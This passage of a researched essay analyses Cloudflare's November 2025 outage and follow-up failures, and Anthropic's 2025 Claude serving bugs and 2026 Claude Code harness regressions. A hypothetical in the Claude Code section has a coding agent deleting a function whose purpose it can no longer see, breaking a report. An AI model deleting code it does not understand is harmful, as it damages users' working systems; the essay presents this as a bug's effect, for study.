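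The last fault was in the code that loaded the file. When the file exceeded the cap, the check correctly produced an error, but the programmer had used `unwrap()`, which in Rust returns the result of an operation if it succeeded and stops the program if it failed. This caused no problem while the file stayed under 200 features. On 18 November the file exceeded the cap, the proxy crashed, and visitors received 5xx codes, which indicate a server fault.

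Several latent faults coincided to cause the outage, and correcting the query alone would have prevented it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan from December, identifies two other changes that would probably have protected customers. The code that read the file could have fallen back on validated default values, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the bot module failed. Raising the cap is a more doubtful remedy, because a limit of 500 might have avoided the crash, but the proxies would then have loaded a file full of duplicates, with unknown effects on the scores.

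The crash then spread through the network because Cloudflare's data centres, in hundreds of cities, all loaded the same faulty file. The file was the shared cause, and its automatic delivery to every machine was the coupling factor.

### Why it looked like an attack

For a while the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers were gradually updating the database cluster, and the query produced a bad file only if it ran on a part that already had the new permissions. Every five minutes, the network could therefore receive a good file and recover, or a bad one and fail. ThousandEyes describes the same test of one service succeeding at 11:35, failing at 11:40 and succeeding again at 11:45. Once the whole cluster had the new permissions, every file was bad and the network stopped recovering.

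Updating the database gradually did not protect the proxies, because whichever part of the database happened to run the query supplied the file for the whole network. The gradual update would have limited the damage if the new permissions had broken the database itself, but the database kept working.

Internal errors do not usually come and go like this, and Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices, had recently flooded Cloudflare's servers with traffic in a series of very large attacks. Then Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside the company's infrastructure, went down too. That was a coincidence, but some engineers took it as a sign that someone was attacking both. The first visible symptom was also misleading, because it appeared in Workers KV, a simple key-value database that other Cloudflare products rely on. The team spent time working on that service, limiting accounts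 and redirecting traffic.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the change to database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Engineers move Workers KV and the Access login service to an older version of the proxy, which reduces the errors |
| 13:37 | Now confident that the feature file is the trigger, engineers concentrate on restoring an earlier version |
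| 14:24 | They stop the creation and distribution of new files and successfully test the old one |
| 14:30 | A good file is in place worldwide and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

From the first errors, engineers took 2 hours and 9 minutes to settle on the file as the trigger, and another 53 minutes to restore most of the traffic. Prince doesn't say how much of that time the theory of an attack cost. (The December plan puts the whole failure at about 2 hours and 10 minutes, without explaining why that is shorter than the three hours in the original timeline.)

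### Services that depended on the proxy

Several Cloudflare products run on other Cloudflare products, so the failure reached services unrelated to bots. Workers KV returned errors because its gateway depended on the core proxy. Access, which companies use to check people's identity before letting them into internal applications, blocked most users who did not already have an open session. Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for the puzzles that separate people from bots, did not load. Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile on its login page, so most customers could not log in to change their settings.

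After the repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard, causing a second period of problems from 14:40 to 15:30. During the outage, diagnostic software had also attached debugging information to every uncaught error, which used so much processing power that responses slowed down. According to Cloudflare's December plan, security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair.

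Some customers got around the outage by changing their DNS records, which direct a web address to a server, so that visitors bypassed Cloudflare. ThousandEyes saw the first such changes at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. X switched at around 13:40 and became reachable again. Without Cloudflare's nearby servers, however, its network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Sites that bypassed Cloudflare also lost its bot filtering.

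### A loud failure and a silent one

At the time, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a replacement, FL2. In September 2025, the company had presented FL2 as safer because it was written in Rust, which rules out classes of bugs that had troubled FL. Both proxies received the same feature file, and both failed. FL2 returned errors, while FL kept serving pages but gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

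Zero lies outside the normal scale. According to Cloudflare's documentation, it means that Bot Management did not evaluate the request, not that the request is safe or human. But zero is less than 30, so the ticket seller's rule would have blocked every visitor. Prince confirms that customers with rules against bots would have seen large numbers of false positives. A rule that blocked scores from 1 to 29 would instead have let every bot through. Customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

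The old proxy was therefore not a safe fallback for anyone who relied on bot scores. But errors in Workers KV and Access fell when engineers moved those services to it at 13:05, presumably because they needed the proxy to pass requests along and didn't use the scores.

FL2's failure produced errors that ordinary monitoring counts, and an automated test detected it within three minutes. FL, the old proxy, failed silently, without producing such errors. If all customers had still been on FL, the graph of server errors would probably have stayed flat, and the first sign might have been complaints from websites whose visitors could not get in. To catch the failure, Cloudflare would have had to monitor the scores themselves, for example the share of requests that scored zero. A silent failure can still do serious damage, since a shop that blocks all its visitors loses as many sales as one that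 shows them an error page.

Cloudflare's email filter also silently became less accurate at detecting spam that day, because it lost access to a source of information about the reputation of internet addresses. Mail delivery continued, and Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers.

Strictly speaking, the FL2 machines suffered a common-mode failure, while the two proxies shared only a common cause, because they failed in different ways. Writing the second proxy in another language did not protect against a fault in the input. The proxies may also have shared some code. InfoQ (2025) reports that Cloudflare had built a layer into the old proxy that let it run Rust modules written for the new one. Prince doesn't say whether the bot module was one of them, although the different symptoms suggest that at least the error handling differed.

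### The repairs, and two more outages before they were finished

Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more global switches for turning features off, keep error reports from using up system resources, and review how every module of the proxy fails.

Cloudflare (2025) reported that seventeen days later, on 5 December, with this work unfinished, another change caused sites that account for about 28% of its web traffic to fail for some 25 minutes. Engineers were gradually raising a memory limit in the firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool did not work with the new limit, so they turned the tool off through a different system, which delivers changes to every server within seconds. They used a kill switch that had worked well before but had never been used on a rule of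 this type. Because of a bug that had been there for years, the old proxy's code then looked for a result that the disabled rule had not produced, and stopped.

This time the new proxy was unaffected, because Rust's type system prevents that kind of error. Neither proxy was reliable in both outages, and the common factor was the instant delivery of a setting or file that nobody had first tried on a few machines. Cloudflare had also promised kill switches as a remedy. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a reliability blog, strongly supports them because operators need ways to change a system that behaves unexpectedly. That seems right, but a switch is also code, and someone has to test it on every type of rule it can disable.

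On 19 December, Cloudflare published its repair plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", with a deadline at the end of March 2026. Cloudflare acknowledged in the plan that configuration changes had skipped the series of gates that new software had to pass, beginning with employees' own traffic.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains how the repair work then caused an outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet how to reach them. To replace a risky manual procedure, engineers had written an automatic job to remove prefixes awaiting deletion. The job's request left the "pending_delete" parameter empty, so the server ignored the filter and returned every prefix, and the job started to delete them all. As in November, a query returned far more than its author expected, and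 the next program acted on the whole result. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system intended to improve reliability had contributed to the incident.

The job worked through the list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes. At that pace it would have withdrawn the rest within another two and a half hours. The incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, including the time to restore everything. An automatic limit on large withdrawals would have stopped the job sooner, and Cloudflare afterwards promised to add one.

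### Whether the repairs work

In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete. A new component called Snapstone releases configuration changes in stages and reverses them if network health metrics get worse. If a proxy cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one, and if it has no old one, it lets traffic through. AI code reviewers enforce a ban on `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. Engineers have backup ways into 18 important internal services, and more than 200 staff took part in an emergency drill on 7 April.

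Cloudflare expects that it would now detect the November fault before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, but in the announcement Cloudflare describes the drill as practice in emergency access and communication, and mentions no test in which engineers fed the proxies an oversized file. Cloudflare also claims that its coding rules would have stopped the November outage before the code was in use. That claim is too strong if it rests on the ban on `unwrap()` alone, because the old proxy did not crash on the bad file but still produced worthless scores.

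Some of the repairs replace outages with failures that are harder to notice. A proxy that keeps an old file detects new bots less well, and one that lets traffic through without a score admits bots that the customer pays to keep out. For most websites either is better than an outage, provided that somebody notices. Cloudflare said in December that its systems would log such errors, and that some services would probably let customers choose between passing and blocking traffic. Staged release also stops a bad file only if the team monitors something that the file changes. A rising error rate would have exposed the fault in FL2, but the team would have had to measure the scores to find the one in FL.

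Later reports describe no repeat of the November outage. Tech Times covered two smaller faults in June 2026, a local hardware failure in Dallas that lasted 20 minutes and a certificate problem that came back two days after Cloudflare fixed it. In late October, Cloudflare attributed a disruption to other companies' firewalls after software updates, according to La Nación's *Cloudflare tiene problemas de funcionamiento que afectan a media internet*. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), a November review of the year's major cloud outages, describes only Cloudflare's February outage. This record is encouraging but short. Before November 2025, Cloudflare had gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic, and the faulty query may have been in place for some of that time.

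## Claude, August and September 2025: three serving faults that looked like one worse model

Cloudflare noticed its outage within minutes because one of its two proxies returned errors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had no such signal in August 2025, when users began to complain that Claude had become worse. Its servers kept answering, and only some of the answers were poor. Anthropic found three separate faults in its serving software, which runs the finished models for customers. The main account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), and most of its figures come from internal data that outsiders cannot check.

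### One model on three kinds of chip

A trained model is a huge set of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, a program loads the weights onto chips and does a long series of multiplications for every word. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each type needs its own optimisations, and a compiler translates the program into instructions for that chip. A Claude model is too large for one chip, so Anthropic spreads it over tens of chips or more.

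Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Routing software passes each request to a group of servers. Anthropic's standard is that the quality of an answer should not depend on which chips produced it.

The model itself does not choose words. At each step it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token i has score u_i, its probability is

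$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. A low temperature shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest scores, and at zero the software takes the most probable token.

Drawing tokens from the whole vocabulary works badly. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up too often. If the tail holds 1% of the probability, a 500-token answer will contain about five tail tokens on average, and fewer than one answer in 100 will contain none. The usual remedy is to cut off the tail before drawing, in one of two ways.

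Suppose a sentence begins "The cat sat on the", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.50, "sofa" 0.20, "floor" 0.15, "chair" 0.10, "roof" 0.04 and "moon" 0.01.

- **Top-k sampling** keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 3 it keeps "mat", "sofa" and "floor".
- **Top-p sampling** keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 it also needs "chair", because the first three reach only 0.85.

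The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to one, and draws a token at random according to them. The advantage of top-p is that the group grows when many continuations are reasonable and shrinks when only one is. Anthropic uses top-p, typically with p at 0.99 or 0.999. Neither method can correct a wrong probability. If an error removes "mat" from the list, "sofa" comes up at least 40% of the time instead of about 20%, and the output doesn't show that it was a second choice.

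### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing a version of Claude Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, with a context window of a million tokens, and had configured some servers for it. On 5 August the routing software began sending some ordinary short requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic does not explain why servers set up for long texts did worse on short ones.

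The error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

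Routing was also "sticky", so once a server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have had to send about 45 requests to have a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. With sticky routing, fewer people encountered the fault, but those who did could get many poor answers in a row while a colleague with the same subscription saw nothing wrong.

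Misrouting was much rarer on the other platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and to Bedrock by 18 September.

### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A change meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belonged in the context. Some users who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Top-p sampling did not filter these tokens out, because it removes only low-probability tokens and the error had made the wrong ones probable.

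The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, Anthropic's largest models, until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the first public notice, in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4.1 to a release of serving software that it had since reversed for that model. Anthropic says it discovered the configuration fault on 2 September, so it apparently reversed the release for Opus 4.1 before it knew what was wrong, and the fault remained in Sonnet 4 for another five days.

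### A workaround that hid a compiler bug

The third fault began with rounding. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits. Claude's software calculates token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as the ordinary 32-bit format, fp32, but much more coarsely. *Control MXU Floating Point Precision* (Ho, 2025), a tutorial for TPU programmers, shows that the next number after 1 in bf16 is 1.0078125, a gap of 1/128. Gaps are narrower for smaller numbers, and between 0.25 and 0.5 they are 1/512, or about 0.002.

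Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.3999. In bf16, both round to 205/512, or 0.400390625, so the tokens tie. In fp32, representable numbers near 0.4 are only about 0.00000003 apart, so the first token stays ahead.

Either format would work if the whole program used it, since it hardly matters which of two nearly equal tokens is chosen. But the part of a TPU that handles such comparisons works natively in fp32. Google's compiler for the chip, XLA, can therefore save time by running some operations in fp32 even if the programmer asked for bf16, and its default setting allows this. Different steps of one calculation can then use different values for the same quantity.

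A hypothetical two-step program shows how the most probable token can be dropped. The first step finds the highest probability in fp32, which is 0.4004. The second step keeps every token whose probability is at least that high, but it reads the rounded values. The leading token's probability is now 0.400390625, slightly less than 0.4004, so the program rejects it. The runner-up is rejected too, and the program has to choose from what remains. Anthropic's real code is more complicated because it has to sort probabilities across many chips, but the company describes the same outcome. Different operations identified different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped.

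Engineers noticed this in December 2024 at temperature zero, where the software should always pick the top token, and added a workaround for that case. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the compiler setting and concluded that the compiler was behaving as designed. On 26 August they released a rewrite of the sampling code that handled the mismatch. They also removed the workaround because they believed the rewrite had made it unnecessary.

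But a missing top token had a second possible cause, and the workaround had been hiding that one as well.

#### What approximate top-k may lose

Finding the most probable tokens exactly is slow on a TPU, which is built for multiplying matrices and has little spare capacity for comparing numbers, so Anthropic had used a faster approximation. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022) presents the algorithm, which was designed to search large databases for similar items. It divides the items into bins, keeps only the best one from each, and sorts those.

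With the six words above and three bins, "mat" might share a bin with "floor", "sofa" with "roof", and "chair" with "moon". The algorithm keeps "mat", "sofa" and "chair", although the true top three include "floor" instead of "chair". If L is the number of bins and k the number of items wanted, the average share of the true top k that it finds is

$$E[\text{recall}] = \left(\frac{L-1}{L}\right)^{k-1}$$

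With 1,000 bins and k = 50, this comes to about 95%. A correct version of the algorithm loses a token only if a more probable one is in the same bin, so it always keeps the most probable token. Anthropic had therefore accepted the approximation, since errors near the bottom of the list should not affect quality.

The compiled version on the TPU broke this guarantee. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results, sometimes without the top token. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, and its size depends on how busy the server is, so the quality of one customer's answer could depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

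After finding the bug, engineers discovered that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow. Anthropic switched to it, moved some additional operations to fp32, and began working with the XLA team to fix the compiler.

The workaround had masked a latent compiler bug, and removing the workaround exposed it. The engineers' decision to remove it was reasonable, because they had found and fixed a real cause of the December problem, but they hadn't shown that it was the only cause. It would have been safer to run the sampling code with and without the workaround on the same inputs, across the batch sizes that occur in practice, and investigate every difference.

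The evidence that the bug affected each model is uneven. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September because users' complaints fitted the bug. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in Anthropic's public incident log, had listed Sonnet 4 as affected on 9 September, so the company became less sure of this as it investigated.

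Roune, who led software development for the third generation of Google's TPUs, considers XLA the most thoroughly tested AI compiler but thinks that approximate top-k, a newer operation, evidently had not been tested enough. Roune ranks bugs that give wrong results intermittently and without an error message as the worst kind, because they can pass every test and then go unnoticed for a long time in use. Roune also separates "buggy AI" from "wrong AI". Users see a bad answer from both, but a wrong AI works as intended and still cannot find the right answer, whereas a buggy AI would have found it if the underlying software had calculated correctly.

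### Why the search took weeks

Requests were first misrouted on 5 August, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late in the month. Complaints had begun early in August, but people often complain that a model has got worse and, as Willison remarked, they often turn out to be mistaken. By the end of August the complaints were also inconsistent, because the symptoms varied by model.

| Model | Fault | Dates |
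|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Misrouting | From 5 August, correction released from 4 September |
| Sonnet 4 | Stray characters | 25 August to 2 September |
| Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | Stray characters | 25 to 28 August |
| Haiku 3.5 | Compiler bug | 26 August to 4 September |
| Opus 3 | Compiler bug (probable) | 26 August to 12 September |

The stray characters and the compiler bug did not affect customers of Bedrock and Vertex AI. The overlap between faults must also have made it hard to tell whether a repair had worked, since complaints about one fault could continue after engineers had fixed another.

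Anthropic's evaluations were too noisy to settle the question. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the model normally solves 70% of them. Chance alone moves the score by about 2 percentage points from run to run. If the routing software misdirects 0.8% of the tasks and the model fails every one of those, the score drops by 0.56 points. Detecting that drop at two standard errors would take more than 50,000 tasks in each of the two runs being compared. Even if 16% of tasks are misrouted and each is 10 points less likely to succeed, the score falls by 1.6 points, still within the noise.

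Real coding tests are about as noisy as this. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a standard set of programming tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

The evaluations had other problems besides their size. A test that bypasses the live routing software cannot find a routing error, however large the sample. Anthropic later promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that it had not been doing so. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray character breaks a line of code, a coding agent may run the program, read the error message and correct the line. The task then counts as solved, even though the user has seen a strange error and waited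 longer.

Anthropic's privacy rules limit how and when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. These rules protect customers, but they also left engineers without many of the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic released changes in stages, first to small "canary" groups, but none of the metrics it monitored changed enough to trigger an alarm. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like ordinary maintenance.

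### Whether this was a common-mode failure

The three faults had separate causes: a routing error, a bad configuration and a compiler bug. Anthropic describes them as separate bugs, and *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025), a short comment on the postmortem, adds that they happened to come close together. Each could have occurred without the others. Without the compiler bug, customers would still have had misrouted requests and Thai characters. So the episode as a whole was neither a common-cause failure nor a coincidence of latent faults. The third fault on its own was such a coincidence, because it required both the compiler bug and the removal of the workaround.

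The stray characters and the compiler bug began within about a day of each other, on TPU servers, in software that selects tokens. Anthropic reports no common cause, but a nuclear analyst would want to examine coupling factors such as the shared hardware and release period before treating the two failures as independent.

The case for calling this a common-mode failure is much stronger if the parts that failed are taken to be the checks. Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, engineers' spot checks and canary releases. None of these exposed the faults before users did, and all failed in the same direction, because they indicated that the service was healthy. In Eckhardt and Lee's account of redundant programs, some inputs are hard for nearly every program. Similarly, some faults are hard for nearly every check to detect. The faults here were intermittent,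 raised no error and often left the final result intact, while several of the checks measured average results.

A benchmark built to compare models was never meant to find a compiler bug, and strictly speaking, a check that could not have caught a fault has not failed. This makes little difference to the remedy, because another benchmark of the same type would probably have missed the faults too.

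Because Claude ran on several kinds of chip, two of the faults did not reach customers on other platforms, as they might have if all the servers had been identical. The variety also multiplied the combinations of chip, model and setting that engineers have to test. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility justified the effect on development speed and customer experience. Anthropic evidently thinks it does, since in 2026 it still trained and ran Claude on all three kinds of chip, saying this lets it match each job to the hardware that suits it best.

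Running a model on several platforms also lets engineers compare them. When users complained about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI's engineers evaluated it separately on each type of hardware. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that they found slight performance problems on some older machines and took those machines out of service. An analysis of user retention partly supported the finding. An average over all the hardware would have diluted the difference.

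### What Anthropic changed, and what else might work

Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy, and asked users to keep sending reports.

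Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, objected that the plan relied on still more evaluations, when what struck him was an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic tests of one piece of code. His criticism has force for the third fault, because a program can check exactly, without benchmarks or statistics, that the most probable token is always in the list. But the compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes and changed with the surrounding operations, so a single simple test could easily have passed. Roune recommends a better technique for this problem, which is to use software that automatically complicates existing tests in ways that should leave the result unchanged.

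This kind of search has become cheaper. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) used AI to look for cases where a compiler produces wrong code. Preliminary experiments with a model released the day after publication suggested that the model had cut the cost of finding each significant bug to perhaps a fifth, with very large error bars. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of 929 bugs in five programs for serving language models, in which more than 35% of the bugs showed up as wrong output, hangs or other symptoms short of a crash. It also cites an analysis in which most bugs had got past the existing tests.

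*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares tokens instead of grading answers. The model's tokens are chosen using random numbers, which a program generates from a starting number called a seed. A trusted copy of the model with the same seed should therefore choose almost exactly the same tokens, and in the paper's tests more than 98% matched. Because each token tests the serving software, a coding agent's later repairs do not hide the error. The method could tell a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

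Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampling bug by letting the software ignore the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and pick evenly from the top 2 or the top 32. On one model the method caught both versions. On another, its standard score could not separate the milder version from harmless differences between types of chip, though it could when the trusted copy ran on the same hardware, and scores that give more weight to rare large errors also helped. That limit matters to a company with three kinds of chip. So does the choice of reference, because a trusted copy that goes through the same faulty compiler may reproduce the bug and approve it. (Karvonen and colleagues cite the Claude incident as a single bug in which the loss of likely tokens led to Thai characters, but by Anthropic's account these were two separate faults.)

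Anthropic has not published a test showing that its new evaluations would have caught the three faults of 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that when users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, the company's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems.

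## Claude Code, March and April 2026: three product settings and a month of complaints

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, the software that turns a language model into a coding agent. The serving software, which had caused the 2025 problems, was working properly.

The harness is a coding agent's integration layer. It sends the model the user's request, a system prompt and a list of tools for tasks such as reading a file or running a command. When the model calls a tool, the harness runs it and sends back the result. The model retains nothing between exchanges, so the harness resends the conversation each time and controls what is included. It also sets how much the model should reason before acting. The three changes affected Claude Code, the related product Claude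 Cowork, and a toolkit for building other agents, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

### Less reasoning by default

Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers or uses a tool. An effort setting controls roughly how much it writes. More reasoning usually produces better work, but it takes longer and uses more tokens, which count towards a subscriber's usage limit. In February, Claude Code ran the new Opus 4.6 at high effort, and the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was only slightly worse and much faster on most tasks. On 4 March the company made medium the default.

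Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it at medium. On 7 April the company reversed the change and called it the wrong trade-off.

Lowering the default was deliberate and the software worked as intended, so no test for bugs could have caught the problem. The release note, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, disclosed the change and recommended medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". The developers misjudged how much the change would hurt performance, which an average can easily obscure. Suppose 5% of tasks are hard, and medium effort cuts the success rate on those from 60% to 30% without affecting the rest. The overall success rate falls by only 1.5 percentage points, but an engineer who does only hard tasks succeeds half as often.

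The reversal apparently took longer than the postmortem suggests. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the 7 April release restored high effort for Team, Enterprise, API and cloud customers, but not for individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists those subscribers' return to high effort on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as new that week. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* places this change one version after the release that, according to the postmortem, had resolved everything. Unless these notes are incomplete, Max subscribers who stayed on Opus 4.6 had the lower default for about seven weeks instead of five.

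### A clean-up that repeated on every turn

Processing a long conversation from the beginning for every message would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic's servers keep the processed text in a cache for a limited time. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, explained in a reply to a user called 6keZbCECT2uB that the cache normally covers every message except the newest, but covers none after an hour without activity. Someone who then returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens can use up a significant part of their usage limit with one message.

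On 26 March Anthropic released a change to make resuming an idle session cheaper and faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to leave out the old reasoning once, because the servers had to process the conversation afresh anyway, and then go back to sending the reasoning in full. Because of a bug, it instead made the API discard all but the most recent block of reasoning on every later turn.

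Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix how a shop rounds its prices, then goes to lunch. To keep the example short, suppose also that each request produces one block of reasoning.

| Time | Request | Reasoning the agent writes | Earlier reasoning it should receive | What it receives with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Correct the rounding | A: add a new function but keep the old one, because the monthly report needs it | None | None |
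| 12:00 | Add a test | B: test half-cent amounts, where the error occurred | A | A |
| 12:10 | Handle refunds | C: treat refunds as negative amounts | A and B | B |
| 12:20 | Tidy up the code | | A, B and C | C |

At 12:20 the agent can still see its edits but not why it made them. It finds two functions that do nearly the same thing, and it may delete the old one and break the monthly report. If it is more careful, it searches the program again to find out why the old function is there, and the programmer sees it repeat work. Interrupting the agent made this worse, because a message sent while it was using a tool started a new turn, and it lost even the reasoning behind its current step.

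The same bug probably used up people's limits. Servers can reuse a cached conversation only up to the first place where the new request differs, so each time the harness dropped a block of reasoning, they had to reprocess the text that followed. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) estimates costs from a price list in which writing a token to the cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading one. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain the complaints about limits, but doesn't say how much text the servers had to reprocess. Other bugs may have contributed. The changelog for 1 April lists fixes for two more cache faults, one of which had affected some resumed sessions since 5 March.

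Anthropic fixed the clearing bug on 10 April. That day's release notes list dozens of fixes but not this one, so a user whose agent had become forgetful could not have learned why from them.

### A limit of 25 words

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The model tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

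While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the length limit lowered scores by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The company says the line caused the problem in combination with other changes to the prompt, which it doesn't identify. Each line in such a combination can be reasonable by itself. For example, one line might ask for short messages and another might tell the agent not to describe its plans, which together could leave the model little room to work through a problem in writing. Someone who reviews only the new line will see nothing wrong with it, so the test has to run the whole prompt with and without that line.

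The 3% figure is weak evidence. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks or runs it is based on, and single runs of a coding agent can differ by several points by chance. Testing many lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models scored lower, and since removing a line has almost no downside, Anthropic was right not to wait for better proof.

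### Why reviews, tests and staff use missed the faults

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but had trouble telling them apart from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. The clearing bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by staff. Engineers then took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

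The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Some customers routinely return to idle sessions. Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. An automated test that finishes within minutes never reaches this state unless it simulates the pause.

Anthropic's staff also often ran a version of Claude Code meant for trying out new features instead of the public one, so they learned little about faults that occurred only in the public version. Two unrelated experiments made the bug still harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even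 when they tested the public version. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers also avoided the bug because of the display change.

Reproducing what customers experience therefore requires matching the server settings, the experiments assigned to the account and the age of the session, as well as the build. The same internal conditions could keep the bug from appearing both when staff used the product and when they tried to reproduce the bug, so these were not fully independent checks.

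The code reviewers could not see the whole problem in one component's code, because the bug lay where Claude Code's handling of conversations met the API and the model's reasoning feature. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the original code changes and the other repositories needed to understand them. The reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This suggests that a reviewer needs both enough ability and enough context. But the test covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic does not report how many attempts were made or how many false alarms the newer model raised.

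A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of the postmortem asked why the continuous evaluations promised after the 2025 faults had not caught the new problems. The postmortem does not explain this, but the evaluations may have bypassed the harness by calling the API directly.

### What users' evidence supports

The most detailed outside evidence is an audit that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, posted on GitHub. It covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April. In a published copy, benvanik explains that Claude wrote the text from one user's logs. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, Laurenzo said every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

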